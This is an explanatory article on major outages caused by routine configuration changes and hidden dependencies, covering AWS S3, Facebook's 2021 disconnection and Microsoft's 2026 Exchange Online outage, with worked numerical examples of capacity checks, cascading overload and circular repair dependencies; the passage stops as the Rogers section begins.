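# Configuration pushes that caused large outages through dependencies operators did not see

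## Configuration pushes and why their dependencies go unseen

A configuration push sends changed settings, rules, data or commands to running computer systems without shipping a new version of the program. Internet companies make such changes constantly, and nearly all are harmless, but a few have stopped very large services. On February 28, 2017, an Amazon engineer entered one wrong input in a command meant to remove a few servers, and the company's S3 storage service in Northern Virginia took more than four hours to return to normal, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. On July 2, 2019, a minor change to the firewall rules of Cloudflare, whose network relays traffic for other companies' websites, took those sites down for 27 minutes, as Graham-Cumming recounts in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (2019). On October 4, 2021, a maintenance command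 meant only to assess Facebook's internal network disconnected it and took down all the company's services, according to Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started*. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to its data files "as part of regular operations", according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), and Windows computers around the world crashed.

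All four changes were routine. Each caused harm through a hidden dependency, a connection through which a change affects a system that the operator did not expect it to affect.

### What counts as configuration, and why it travels fast

Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter on keeping services reliable, divides a system into its software, the data it works with and its configuration, which it loosely defines as an interface through which people modify the system's behaviour. These categories can overlap, according to the chapter, because configuration files can contain small programs and data sets can contain code. In Meta's *Configurations* (2026), a company podcast, engineers Ishwari Aghav and Joe Romano describe a central store that holds the company's settings, including feature switches, routing tables, security rules and maps of which machines hold which data.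 People write some of these files and automated jobs write others. Commands count as configuration too, because telling servers to shut down changes a running system just as editing a file does.

A new version of a program usually takes hours to reach every machine, but a new setting can get there in seconds because the program picks it up while running. Romano reports that settings regularly reach Meta's whole fleet in five seconds or less. At Cloudflare in 2019, new software went first to a site that only employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test sites. These stages took hours or days. Firewall rules skipped them by design so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks, and the rules reached every machine in about two seconds.

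There are good reasons why companies handle configuration changes differently from code changes. Speed matters most in an emergency, when the quickest fix is often a configuration change. Romano adds that many services may share one setting, so no single service can release it on its own schedule. Configuration is also harder to test. *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (Surfing Complexity, 2021) asks whether anyone has ever written a unit test for a configuration value, and suggests that companies have probably just put more effort into making code changes safe. It also raises the possibility, without committing to it, that configuration may be inherently hard to release gradually.

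Cloudflare's later history suggests that operators exempt configuration from software release checks more from habit than because of anything inherent in configuration. After two further global outages in late 2025, the company conceded in *Code Orange* (2025) that it had never applied the release checks it used for software to configuration. By spring 2026, after a little over two quarters of work, Cloudflare had built a system that releases most internal configuration changes gradually, monitors them for problems and reverses them automatically.

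### The machinery a change passes through

Large services have a control plane, which determines and distributes settings, and a data plane, which handles user traffic according to them. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets by rules that the control plane creates and distributes. Control planes have more components than data planes and so more ways to fail, but even a control plane that is working correctly will distribute a bad setting.

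A health check automatically tests whether a machine or site is working, and the result often triggers an automatic action. A load balancer, which spreads requests over a group of servers, normally sends traffic only to the servers that pass. If every server fails the check at once, AWS load balancers send traffic to all of them.

In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to successively larger groups of machines, with a check after each group. The first small group is called the canary. In Meta's short version, a change runs on test machines for 10 to 15 minutes and in one region for another 10 minutes before it goes everywhere.

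Rollback means returning to the settings or program version in use before the change. Google's engineers prefer it to patching a broken system under pressure, but it works only while operators can still reach the machines. For changes that might lock operators out, the engineers recommend automatic reversal, which they compare to the way a desktop computer restores the old screen resolution unless the user confirms the new one before a countdown ends.

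The Domain Name System (DNS), which serves the whole internet, translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. A computer sends the name to a resolver, which returns the address if it has stored it and otherwise fetches it from name servers that the name's owner usually runs.

Networks on the internet use BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol, to announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. A network can also withdraw a block, and if no other announcement covers those addresses, traffic can no longer reach them. DNS depends on BGP because name servers, like other machines, have addresses that traffic must reach. Martinho and Strickx observed in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that some Facebook addresses still had routes during the 2021 outage but were of little use because the routes to the company's name servers were gone.

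### Expected and actual effects

When a configuration change affects a system that its author did not expect it to affect, the hidden dependencies are whatever connected that system to the change. The actual effects depend on the machinery, while the expected effects depend on assumptions held by one person or built into one program. A dependency can therefore be hidden from the engineer who makes a change and obvious to a colleague.

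Suppose an online bookshop runs four services: Search, Checkout, Shipping and Reviews. An engineer on the Search team wants faster results, so she raises one setting, the size of the cache (the memory where Search keeps recent answers), from 2 gigabytes to 10. She expects the change to affect only Search, so E = {Search}.

Search shares a server with Checkout, and the server has 16 gigabytes of memory. Search needs 2 gigabytes plus its cache, which the new setting raises from 2 to 10. Checkout needs 3 in the morning and 6 in the evening, when most customers buy. Under the old setting, the evening total was 2 + 2 + 6 = 10. Under the new one, the morning total is 2 + 10 + 3 = 15, which fits, and the engineer sees faster searches and no errors. In the evening the total rises to 2 + 10 + 6 = 18, so the server runs out of memory and Checkout stops taking orders.

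Shipping has its own server, but an hourly job copies the settings of all the services into one file, which Shipping reads when it starts. Years ago, a programmer wrote the code that reads this file to accept only a single digit for each cache size, because no service then had a cache above 9 gigabytes. A cache size of 10 makes the program reject the whole file, so Shipping fails to start at its next restart. Reviews has its own server and doesn't read such a file, so it keeps running. Therefore A = {Search, Checkout, Shipping}, and A − E = {Checkout, Shipping}.

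The blast radius of a bad change is how many machines, customers or services it can harm before someone or something stops it. It depends on how fast the change spreads as well as on how systems are connected. If the shop had ten servers like the shared one, and the engineer had changed one of them and waited a full day, Checkout would have failed on one server in ten, even with the dependency just as hidden.

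One weakness of the model is that it counts systems and ignores the kind of effect. CrowdStrike's update reached the Windows machines it was meant for, so the unexpected effect shows up in A − E only if one counts the operating system and the CrowdStrike program running on it as two systems.

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the report of a 2017 workshop at which engineers from several companies compared their narrow escapes, describes a real case similar to the bookshop's. One team wanted to set up a single test server, but the installation failed because of an incompatible version of Apache, a program that serves web pages. Someone edited the server's recipe, the instructions that an automation tool follows, to force the newest version. The tool, which checked for new recipes every ten minutes, found this one and began upgrading several hundred servers, on which the new Apache would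 not start. The team also lost monitoring tools, because they needed Apache too. E contained one server, while A contained most of the fleet and its monitoring tools. The site stayed up because the update process happened to be broken on a handful of servers.

The other teams at the workshop had been surprised in much the same way, and "I didn't know that it worked this way" was a common reaction. The SNAFUcatchers' explanation is that nobody sees a running system directly. Engineers type commands, look at screens, and infer the rest from a mental model that is incomplete to begin with and goes stale as other people change things. The report opens with "Woods' theorem", an unproven maxim that as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly. The companies chose their own cases, so the workshop does not show how common such surprises are.

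The maxim could, however, come true in Meta's central store. Anyone can write a file there and any service can read it, so the author of a change may not know which services use the file. Romano says one of his team's current problems is that services load their settings in different ways. Some, such as Shipping, read a file only when they start, so a bad value can pass through an entire rollout and cause damage much later.

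### The trigger and the latent defect

The trigger is the change that starts an outage, and the latent defect is an existing fault that the trigger activates. In Shipping's case, the trigger was the new cache size and the latent defect was the one-digit limit, which had done no harm for years.

Weeks often pass between the release of a bug and the configuration change that triggers it. *The Bug Waited 26 Days* (2026) describes how Fastly, a company that delivers web content, released a bug on May 12, 2021, and a customer's valid setting activated it on June 8. A staged rollout of the faulty code may not expose the bug. Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of a 2025 outage, in which Google had released new code region by region without incident because nothing had yet run the part that later failed.

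Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* reports that configuration pushes triggered 31 per cent of the company's outages from 2010 to 2017, compared with 37 per cent for new program versions. Google's engineers record triggers and root causes separately when they write up an outage, so these figures show how outages began but not what was already wrong.

Blaming the last person to act loses this second piece of information. If the bookshop reprimands the Search engineer and sets the cache back to 2, Shipping recovers but the one-digit limit stays in the code. The next team that sets its cache to 12 gigabytes will bring Shipping down again and will look careless too. Meta's reviewers have a motto that they blame the systems and not the people. Romano thinks this matters more as automation spreads, since blaming an AI for a bad change achieves nothing.

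Cook, a physician, rejects the idea of a root cause in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argues that complex systems always contain many flaws, each too small to cause an accident alone, and that an accident happens when several combine. Graham-Cumming listed eleven contributing causes for Cloudflare's 27-minute outage.

Checkout's failure is a better test of the vocabulary than Shipping's because the defect is hard to identify. Search used the memory its setting allowed, and Checkout used the same amount as every evening. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, write from experience at Google that most unexpected outages come from interactions like this, in which every part works as specified. An engineer repairing the shop should probably call the lack of a memory limit between the two services a latent defect, but that label is much easier to apply after the outage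 than before it.

### What someone could have known beforehand

Whether the author of a change could have foreseen its effects depends first on where, if anywhere, someone had written the dependency down. The evidence comes in three grades:

1. *Readable.* The person or AI agent making the change (an AI agent being a language model that acts through tools, here by running commands or changing settings) had access to a file, document or display that contained the dependency.
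2. *Held elsewhere.* Only another team's code or records contained it.
3. *Unrecorded.* Nobody had written it down, and only running the change could reveal it.

Shipping's one-digit limit was recorded elsewhere, in Shipping's own code. A list of which services run on which server would show that Checkout shared a server, but if nobody had ever measured how much memory Checkout uses in the evening, the fact that decided the outcome was unrecorded. The SNAFUcatchers call such unrecorded weaknesses dark debt. According to a passage from their report reproduced in *Dark debt* (2018), these weaknesses exist mainly in the interactions between parts, so examining the parts does not reveal them.

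The grade also depends on who is making the change. If the bookshop let every engineer read every team's code, the Search engineer could have read the one-digit limit but would still have had little reason to open Shipping's files. An AI agent with the same permissions could read far more of those files before making the change, though neither it nor the engineer could read anything that nobody had recorded.

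Grading how visible a dependency was in a real outage often requires inference. In post-mortems, their written accounts of an incident and its causes, companies explain what broke and what they will repair, but seldom mention who had access to which information. AWS, for instance, writes that the engineer in 2017 followed an established playbook and that the servers removed by mistake supported two other subsystems, but doesn't mention whether the playbook or the tool showed that those subsystems depended on the servers.

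Cook's warning about hindsight applies here too. Once people know how an accident ended, the facts leading up to it look far more obvious than they did at the time. A dependency counts as readable even if it appeared on one line among ten thousand, so that grade shows the most an operator could have known and is poor evidence of carelessness.

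## Removing or filling capacity that other systems share

In the bookshop, Search and Checkout shared the same 16 gigabytes of memory, and a change to one left the other without enough. Two real outages happened in a similar way on a far larger scale. In 2017 an Amazon engineer removed servers that other parts of the S3 storage service needed. In November 2026 an automated system at Microsoft moved one service's traffic onto servers that another service was already using, and the crowding, combined with a fault in the software on those servers, caused a worldwide email outage.

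### The S3 outage of February 28, 2017

S3 stores files for other companies and for many of Amazon's own services. On the morning of the outage, the S3 team was investigating why the billing system was slow. At 9:37 Pacific time, an authorized team member ran a command from the playbook, a written procedure for recurring tasks. The command was meant to remove a few servers that supported a subsystem billing uses.

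The wrong input also removed servers that supported the index and placement subsystems, according to AWS. The index subsystem keeps the location and descriptive data of every object in the region, and S3 needs it for every read, list, write or delete request. The placement subsystem allocates storage for new objects. Only writes need it, but it cannot work properly unless the index is working. Both subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve any requests until the restarts had progressed far enough.

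The failure then spread to services that keep their data in S3. Customers in the region could not reliably start new virtual machines or run code on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. Virtual disks that needed data from a backup copy in S3 also had trouble.

By 12:26, almost three hours after the command, the index had enough capacity for S3 to begin reading, listing and deleting objects again, and by 13:18 the index had recovered fully. The placement subsystem could start recovering only once the index was working. It finished at 13:54, so customers waited about an hour and a half longer to store new objects than to read existing ones. Some of Amazon's other services took longer still, because work had piled up while S3 was down.

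For the first two hours, AWS could not mark individual services as failing on its public status page because the console that staff use to edit the page needed S3. AWS posted on Twitter and in a banner instead until 11:37.

The S3 team had designed these subsystems to keep working when they lost servers, and had routinely removed and replaced capacity since the service began, with little or no effect on customers. But this experience didn't show how long a full restart would take. In its larger regions, AWS had not completely restarted either subsystem for many years, S3 had grown massively in the meantime, and nobody had a current estimate. The restart took longer than the engineers expected, partly because they had to run safety checks on the index's data before relying on it.

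The mistyped input started the outage, which lasted so long mostly because operators had not practised restarting the index. If the index had come back in ten minutes, the same typo would have caused a short interruption.

### A minimum for every subsystem

Amazon made two changes to the tool. It now removes servers more slowly, and it refuses a removal that would take any subsystem below its minimum required capacity. The second change can be written as a rule. If subsystem *s* has *n* servers, the command would remove *r* of them and the subsystem needs at least *m*, the tool proceeds only if

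n − r ≥ m for every subsystem *s*.

Amazon has not published its server counts, so this example uses invented numbers. A region has 400 servers, and an engineer wants to remove 4 of the 40 that support billing. An error in the input makes the command also remove 62 index servers and 32 placement servers.

| Subsystem | Servers | Minimum | Left after the intended command | Left after the mistyped command |
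|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing support | 40 | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| Index | 240 | 180 | 240 | 178 |
| Placement | 120 | 90 | 120 | 88 |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 396 | 302 |

The tool allows the intended command and refuses the mistyped one, which would leave the index and placement subsystems two servers short each. A tool that checked only the total would allow the mistyped command, because 302 servers would remain and the minimum is 300. The rule has to cover every subsystem, including those the engineer was not thinking about, so the tool needs a record of which subsystem each server supports. The engineer then does not have to remember these dependencies, because the tool checks them every time.

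The speed limit is useful when the minimum is wrong. Suppose the index has grown to need 200 servers, but nobody has raised the minimum from 180. A command to remove 55 of the 240 index servers leaves 185, so it passes the check. If the tool removes all 55 at once, the index is immediately 15 servers short. If it removes one a minute, the index reaches 200 after forty minutes and errors begin with the next removal. An engineer who notices and stops the command five minutes later still has 195 servers, and needs to put back only 5 to end the shortage instead of 15.

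AWS wrote that the new safeguards would prevent an incorrect input from triggering a similar event. That seems right for this tool, as long as someone keeps the minimum capacity levels up to date. Other tools could still have had the same weakness, and AWS said it was auditing them for similar checks.

Neither change makes a restart faster. To speed up restarts, AWS relied on dividing services into small partitions, which it calls cells. A failure in one cell should harm only that cell, and a team can rehearse recovering a cell much more easily than recovering a whole region. AWS brought forward its work to divide the index further, which it had planned for later in 2017.

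A minimum-capacity check has a narrower scope than it first appears to have. A group of servers copes as long as

L ≤ n × k,

where *L* is the load in requests per second, *n* is the number of servers and *k* is the number of requests each server can handle per second. The S3 command broke this condition by lowering *n*. Extra traffic can break it by raising *L*, and a software fault can break it by lowering *k*, and a tool that inspects only removals will notice neither. In Microsoft's outage all three quantities moved in the wrong direction.

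### Exchange Online, November 12 and 13, 2026

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes. Other products, such as Copilot and SharePoint, lost the features that rely on Exchange. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) mentions reports of disrupted communications at businesses, governments, schools and healthcare providers.

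Users reach Exchange through a network gateway, a large group of servers that accept connections and pass them to the services behind it. Microsoft runs two such gateways and built them differently so that many services can move to one when the other has trouble, but Exchange is too big to move.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the following week. In a statement quoted in *Global outage* (Ayobami, 2026), Microsoft first blamed an issue from an earlier capacity upgrade that surfaced after a network change, and added that the disruption was "not related to cyber or AI/agents". It gave a fuller account in its *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 15, and replaced that on November 20 with its final review, the *Post Incident Report* (2026). The two reports agree on most of the mechanism.

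In July Microsoft began installing a Windows fix that it had prepared specifically for the gateway servers. The fix contained a defect involving a lock, which lets only one task at a time use shared data. Other tasks that need the data must wait, which engineers call contention. Under certain kinds of load, the queue inside one Windows process grew until the server ran out of processor time and memory and stopped responding.

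More processor cores made this worse, presumably because more tasks then ran at once and competed for the lock. Microsoft's load tests did not reveal the problem. They tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores, and a different mix of traffic from the one the gateway later received. The change spread worldwide over several weeks and did no visible harm for more than three months.

At 01:07 UTC on November 12, an automated system moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, from the other gateway onto the one that Exchange uses. Microsoft describes such moves as a normal part of operations. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's servers were out of service at the time. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but Microsoft's final report attributes it to planned maintenance. Load rose through the day, and the gateway began to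 fail a little over fifteen hours after the move, as North American traffic peaked.

A routine failover, an automatic transfer of traffic from one system to another, triggered the outage in combination with the maintenance and the time of day. By a strict definition this was hardly a configuration outage, since nobody had pushed a bad settings file and the latent defect had arrived in a program update. It belongs beside the S3 outage because the failover changed how running systems behaved without a new version of any program, and because it affected people who used only email, which now shared servers with Teams.

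### How the load moved from server to server

When a fraction *f* of a group of servers is out and the same traffic spreads evenly over the rest, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its usual load. That load is about 16 per cent higher than usual with 14 per cent of the servers out, double with half out, and five times as high with 80 per cent out. The early losses add little load to each remaining server, which is one reason a shortage of 14 per cent can look harmless.

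Microsoft says that it was harmless by itself, and that all three conditions together would have been within normal operating limits without the defect. Invented figures show how both statements can be true. Suppose the gateway has 100 servers, each of which can normally handle 120 requests per second but only 80 with the July defect. Peak email traffic is 6,000 requests per second, and Teams adds 900.

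| Situation | Requests per second | Servers working | Load on each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak hour, email only | 6,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Peak hour, 14 servers out | 6,000 | 86 | 69.8 |
| Peak hour with Teams | 6,900 | 100 | 69 |
| Peak hour with Teams, 14 servers out | 6,900 | 86 | 80.2 |

Only the last row exceeds 80 requests per server, and no row comes near 120. A check like Amazon's would not have helped here, because anyone who believed that each server could handle 120 would have calculated that 6,900 requests need 58 servers, seen that 86 were available, and approved the maintenance. With the defect, that load needed at least 87 servers.

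Once the first server freezes, the other 85 each receive 81.2 requests per second, so another freezes and the load on the rest rises again. When 20 are left, each receives 345 requests per second, five times the 69 it would receive if all 100 were working. With the real defect, higher load made a freeze more likely, but there was no such sharp threshold. This fits the isolated server failures that Microsoft recorded in some regions during the fifteen hours after the Teams move. Automated repairs dealt with those failures.

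At 16:17 UTC, Microsoft's traffic management began redirecting users from servers with connection problems to healthy ones. This usually protects users when a server has a fault of its own, such as a broken disk. But these servers had failed from load, so redirecting their traffic increased the load on the healthy servers and spread the failure. In less than two hours the defect had appeared across the fleet, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

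Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) analyses traffic records that the network-monitoring firm Kentik combines from many broadband providers. In those records, Exchange traffic fell first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 and 17:34 UTC. Most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes, and London, Brazil and India by 17:52. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84 per cent.

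Infoblox dates the start of the outage to 17:35, while Microsoft dates it to 16:20, when its staff received a high-priority alert. The two times probably mark different stages of the outage, since Kentik's data show that traffic collapsed more than an hour after the alert.

Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of units, groups these into regions and puts barriers between them, much as AWS divides services into cells. The barriers should have kept the failure from spreading worldwide, but Microsoft reports that they did not stop the cascade "due to a separate issue". A partition can contain an overload only if its traffic stays inside it when it fails. The order in which cities lost service is consistent with traffic spilling from one region to the next, but does not prove it. Operators who rely on partitions to limit outages need to test them while a region is failing, because in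 normal operation there is no overload to contain.

### An overload that sustains itself

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive soon moved off the failing gateway, and in Kentik's data they kept to their usual daily patterns. Exchange stayed down through the night, even though the extra load that had helped start the trouble was gone and the North American peak had passed.

Researchers call this a metastable failure, an overload that keeps itself going after its original cause is gone. Infoblox, which cites a 2021 paper by Bronson and colleagues for the idea, gives the example of email programs on users' devices, which try again when they get no answer. If enough programs are waiting, their retries overload each server that comes back, so the programs keep retrying.

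Kentik measured the retry loop by comparing connections in each direction with the level expected for the time of day. Within an hour of the collapse, responses from Microsoft had fallen about 73 per cent below the expected level. Connection attempts by users' devices rose as much as 68 per cent above it. The retries could still reach the servers because Microsoft's network, unlike Facebook's in 2021, remained reachable throughout, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*.

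The invented gateway shows why removing the cause was not enough. Suppose Teams has left, the 14 missing servers are back, and all 100 start up together. Ordinary peak demand is 6,000 requests per second, or 60 per server, which even the defective software can handle. But if retries raise demand by 68 per cent, to 10,080 requests per second, each server gets about 101 and freezes again. With the same users and servers, the service can work or fail depending on whether it was working a minute earlier.

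To recover, the operator has to hold back some of the waiting traffic or increase the servers' capacity. Microsoft could not quickly undo the July change, because it was months old and the usual rollback tools did not cover it, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier behaviour. In the example, the update brings each server back to 120 requests per second, so 84 servers can handle all 10,080. Ten servers would be overloaded even with the update, because each would receive more than a thousand requests per second.

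Microsoft's engineers took servers out of service, installed the update, restarted them and returned them to use, in batches that could exceed half of a region. They may have used such large batches, rather than beginning with a few machines as is usually advised, because the first few would have received all the waiting traffic that night. The company's automated recovery did not help because its designers had not planned for so many servers being unresponsive at once.

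It is less clear than Infoblox suggests that Exchange was a metastable failure in the full sense. Infoblox describes a failure in which the backlog keeps a system down even after the original fault is gone. In Exchange, the trigger was gone, but the July defect remained on the servers until the update reached them. Responses also stayed low overnight even though attempts eased. When recovery began at around 11:20 UTC, the waiting devices reconnected in a rush, but this time service continued to recover. Retries and the defect probably kept the service down together, but Kentik's figures don't show how much each contributed.

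Estimates of the outage's length vary by location and counting method. Microsoft officially puts it at 23 hours and 50 minutes, ending at 16:10 UTC on November 13. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026) noticed his own email returning at around 10:00, after nearly 18 hours. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 on November 14 because it was still monitoring the service and clearing delayed messages.

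### What the operator could have read

In the S3 case, whether the command was safe depended on which subsystems the selected servers supported. AWS must have had that on record somewhere, because soon afterwards it built a tool that checks each subsystem's minimum capacity. With access to that record, the engineer, or an AI agent doing the same job, could have listed the servers the command would select and looked up each one before running it. People following an established playbook rarely do this, and the playbook exists partly so that they don't have to.

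There was no record of how long the restart would take. AWS's statement about restarts covers only its larger regions, so figures from smaller regions may have existed, but they would have been a poor guide to an index that had grown for years. Only a rehearsal could have shown how long it would take. An agent that knew there had been no rehearsal could still have treated a full restart as something to avoid in almost any circumstances, and removed the servers a few at a time.

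In the Exchange outage, an automated system rather than an engineer moved Teams off the other gateway. Microsoft has not explained what the system checked beforehand or why Teams had to move. Anyone watching the service could probably have seen much of the relevant information. Microsoft knew that part of the gateway was out and expected it back, its own system had moved Teams, and the North American peak comes every working day. The scattered server failures after 01:07 were the best warning, but among thousands of servers, a few failures that automated repair fixes look normal.

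An agent watching the gateway that morning might have connected those failures with the Teams move and proposed sending Teams back before the peak. That would have been an easy precaution if the other gateway was fit to take the traffic again, as it was by the time Teams moved back during the outage. Fifteen hours passed between the move and the collapse, far more time than the S3 engineer had. But the agent would have been acting on a suspicion, and earlier failovers had caused no trouble.

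Whoever ran the load tests had records of which machines the test laboratory used. Comparing those records with an inventory of the gateway's hardware could have shown that the tests favoured machines with fewer cores. Nobody had recorded the load at which a production server would freeze. Microsoft could have measured it in advance by running the July change on the newest gateway hardware with Teams and Exchange traffic together, but nobody had a particular reason to choose that combination until November 12.

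## Network changes that also cut off the repair tools

During the S3 and Exchange outages, the network between the engineers and the broken servers kept working, so the engineers could use it to make repairs. A change to the network can cut off that access. Facebook lost its whole internal network on October 4, 2021, and Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, lost its own on July 8, 2022. In both cases, a routine change took down the network within minutes, and engineers then spent hours regaining access to their equipment.

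### How Facebook disconnected itself

Facebook's large data centres store its data and do most of the computing, while its smaller sites connect the company to the rest of the internet. A private network called the backbone links them all with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. When someone opens the app, the request goes to the nearest small site and then over the backbone to a data centre, and the answer returns the same way.

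Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a cable or update a router, a machine that directs traffic. During one of these jobs, according to Facebook, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity took down every connection in it. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

Facebook has published neither the command nor the bug. In a later conference talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, Richard (2022) attributes the outage to configuration changes that maintenance commands made on the backbone routers. Draining a router means moving traffic away from it, usually so that someone can work on it. The talk's title therefore suggests that the command drained every backbone router at once, whereas engineers normally drain only a few.

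Fred Cohen, a security consultant quoted in Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, called Facebook negligent, arguing that all tools have bugs and that a command with such consequences needs more than one safeguard. Facebook's account mentions no second check and no limit on how much of the backbone one command could take down, so his complaint about safeguards seems fair. It is harder to judge whether the company was negligent without knowing what the bug was.

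The loss of the backbone then caused a second failure. The small sites also house Facebook's name servers, and each site announces its name servers' addresses through BGP. The name servers withdraw these announcements if they cannot reach the data centres, because losing contact suggests a bad network connection. With the backbone gone, this happened at every site, so nobody outside could reach the name servers even though they were still running.

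Facebook said its backbone failed before the routes were withdrawn, but many retellings leave out the backbone and say the command withdrew the routes directly. It looked that way from outside at first. The day after the outage, *Facebook Outage Analysis* (Medina, 2021) still said the withdrawals had triggered it. But ThousandEyes, the monitoring company that supplied Medina's measurements, had recorded connection errors around the world just before the names stopped working. Two days after the outage, Medina noted that these errors fitted Facebook's account.

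Further evidence comes from one broad route announcement, covering two of Facebook's four name servers, that stayed in place throughout the outage. Traffic that followed it reached only the edge of Facebook's network. Medina acknowledges that this route may never have been set up to carry name-server traffic, so the observation isn't conclusive. In a 2019 Google outage, which is a clearer comparison, maintenance shut down the controllers for one region of the network, and traffic failed at the edge in the same way even though Google's BGP announcements continued.

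If Facebook had restored only its route announcements, users would have received addresses for services that still could not reach their data. Moving the DNS records to another company would have had the same limitation, and it would have been slow because other computers could keep the old list of Facebook's name servers for two days.

Martinho and Strickx recorded the outage from Cloudflare's network. The table gives their times, except for the last, which is Medina's.

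| Time (UTC) | What observers outside Facebook saw |
|---|---|
| 15:40 | A burst of routing changes from Facebook |
| 15:50 | Cloudflare's public resolver can no longer find facebook.com |
| 15:51 | Cloudflare's engineers open an incident, suspecting their own resolver |
| 15:58 | They notice that the routes to Facebook's name servers are gone |
| 21:00 | Routing changes resume, with a peak at 21:17 |
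| 21:20 | The resolver can find facebook.com again |
| 21:28 | Facebook appears to be reconnected to the internet |
| 22:45 | Most users can reach Facebook |

Medina saw name lookups begin to fail at about 15:40, ten minutes earlier than Cloudflare did. Routing changes can take up to ten minutes to reach some providers, which may explain the difference. The withdrawals also affected resolvers around the world, which had to handle about 30 times their usual number of queries because apps and people kept retrying.

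### A health check that every site fails at once

The rule that made the name servers withdraw is sensible when only one site is cut off. Suppose a digger cuts the cable between one of a company's five sites and its data centres. That site may give out outdated addresses if it keeps answering, but if it withdraws, BGP sends its users to the other sites and they notice little.

If each of the five sites independently loses its connection on one day in a thousand, the chance that all five lose it on the same day is 0.001⁵, or one in a thousand trillion, which a designer can reasonably ignore. But the sites share a backbone. If a bad command takes down the whole backbone on one day in ten thousand, the chance of losing all five together is at least one in ten thousand, a hundred billion times higher than if the sites failed only independently.

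Site A's test of its own connection cannot distinguish these situations, because it fails in the same way in both. Under a safer rule, a failing site withdraws only if at least one other site passes the check, so if all sites fail, none withdraws.

| Sites that fail the check | Sites still announced if each follows its own check | Sites still announced under the safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
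| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

When every server fails its health checks, Amazon's DNS service, like its load balancers, sends requests to all of them. AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* calls this a mode of last resort. One reason for it is that an application can fail its health checks and still serve users. Another is that losing one server can overload the others. If one of three servers drops out and the other two then fail under the extra load, the service goes back to spreading requests over all three.

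The third row of the table shows a weakness in the rule: one site has to serve everybody when the other four fail. A stricter version would let only a certain share of the sites withdraw. Both versions require counting failures across sites, which a network fault can disrupt. During a large break in the internet, Amazon's DNS locations may receive reports from only some of the health checkers and get different results. A location therefore treats a destination as healthy even if only a portion of the checkers it can reach report it healthy.

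A last-resort rule would not have kept Facebook's service running, because the name servers would have sent users to a network with no connection to the company's data. The rule could have kept some internal tools working, but Facebook has not said how many tools failed only because they lacked DNS, so the benefit is hard to estimate.

### Locked out of the repair

Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres in the normal way because the networks were down, and the loss of DNS broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Out-of-band access, a separate route to the equipment for use when the main network fails, was also down, and Facebook did not explain why. In *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021), a network architect guessed that this route needed a login server that the engineers could no longer reach.

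A circular dependency exists when a system needs, for its own repair, something that works only when the system itself works. The loop can be long enough that nobody notices it. Here is an invented one:

- To repair the backbone, engineers need the router tool.
- The router tool needs the login service.
- The login service needs DNS.
- DNS needs the backbone.

Four teams could each know one of these facts and see no problem. The loop does harm only when the backbone fails. Changing any one dependency in the loop would remove it, for example by letting the router tool accept a password stored on the router.

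Such circular dependencies are common. In 2019, engineers repairing Google's network had to reach its controllers over the same network that was down. In Google's disaster drills, according to the article on circular dependencies, a loss of login servers locked people out of their workstations, and a failed configuration server stopped staff from sending alerts to another location. Cloudflare's staff were locked out of their own tools in 2019. In a milder case, Amazon's status console depended on S3. The article suggests that reliability encourages these dependencies because people stop thinking of a service as something that can fail.

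Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures. Facebook's account does not confirm reports on Twitter that employees could not open office doors, or later claims that someone had used an angle grinder to get to a router.

Facebook defended its strict security, arguing that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That trade is reasonable, but it explains only part of the delay. Security slowed the work on site, but engineers had to go there because both remote routes had failed, and a working out-of-band network could have been just as secure. Facebook did not publish how much each problem added to the delay.

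Once the backbone was back, the engineers still could not turn everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. A sudden return to full load could have endangered the electrical systems and the caches, and a surge of users could have caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this with "storm drills", in which engineers take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They drew on that experience to raise the load gradually, and no further large failure followed. But no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone, so the engineers had more practice at restarting data centres than at getting into them without a network.

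### Rogers, July 8, 2022

The Rogers outage cut off more than 12 million customers, including home internet users, mobile subscribers and the Interac payment service, for about 26 hours. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, published an independent review with some technical details removed, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024).

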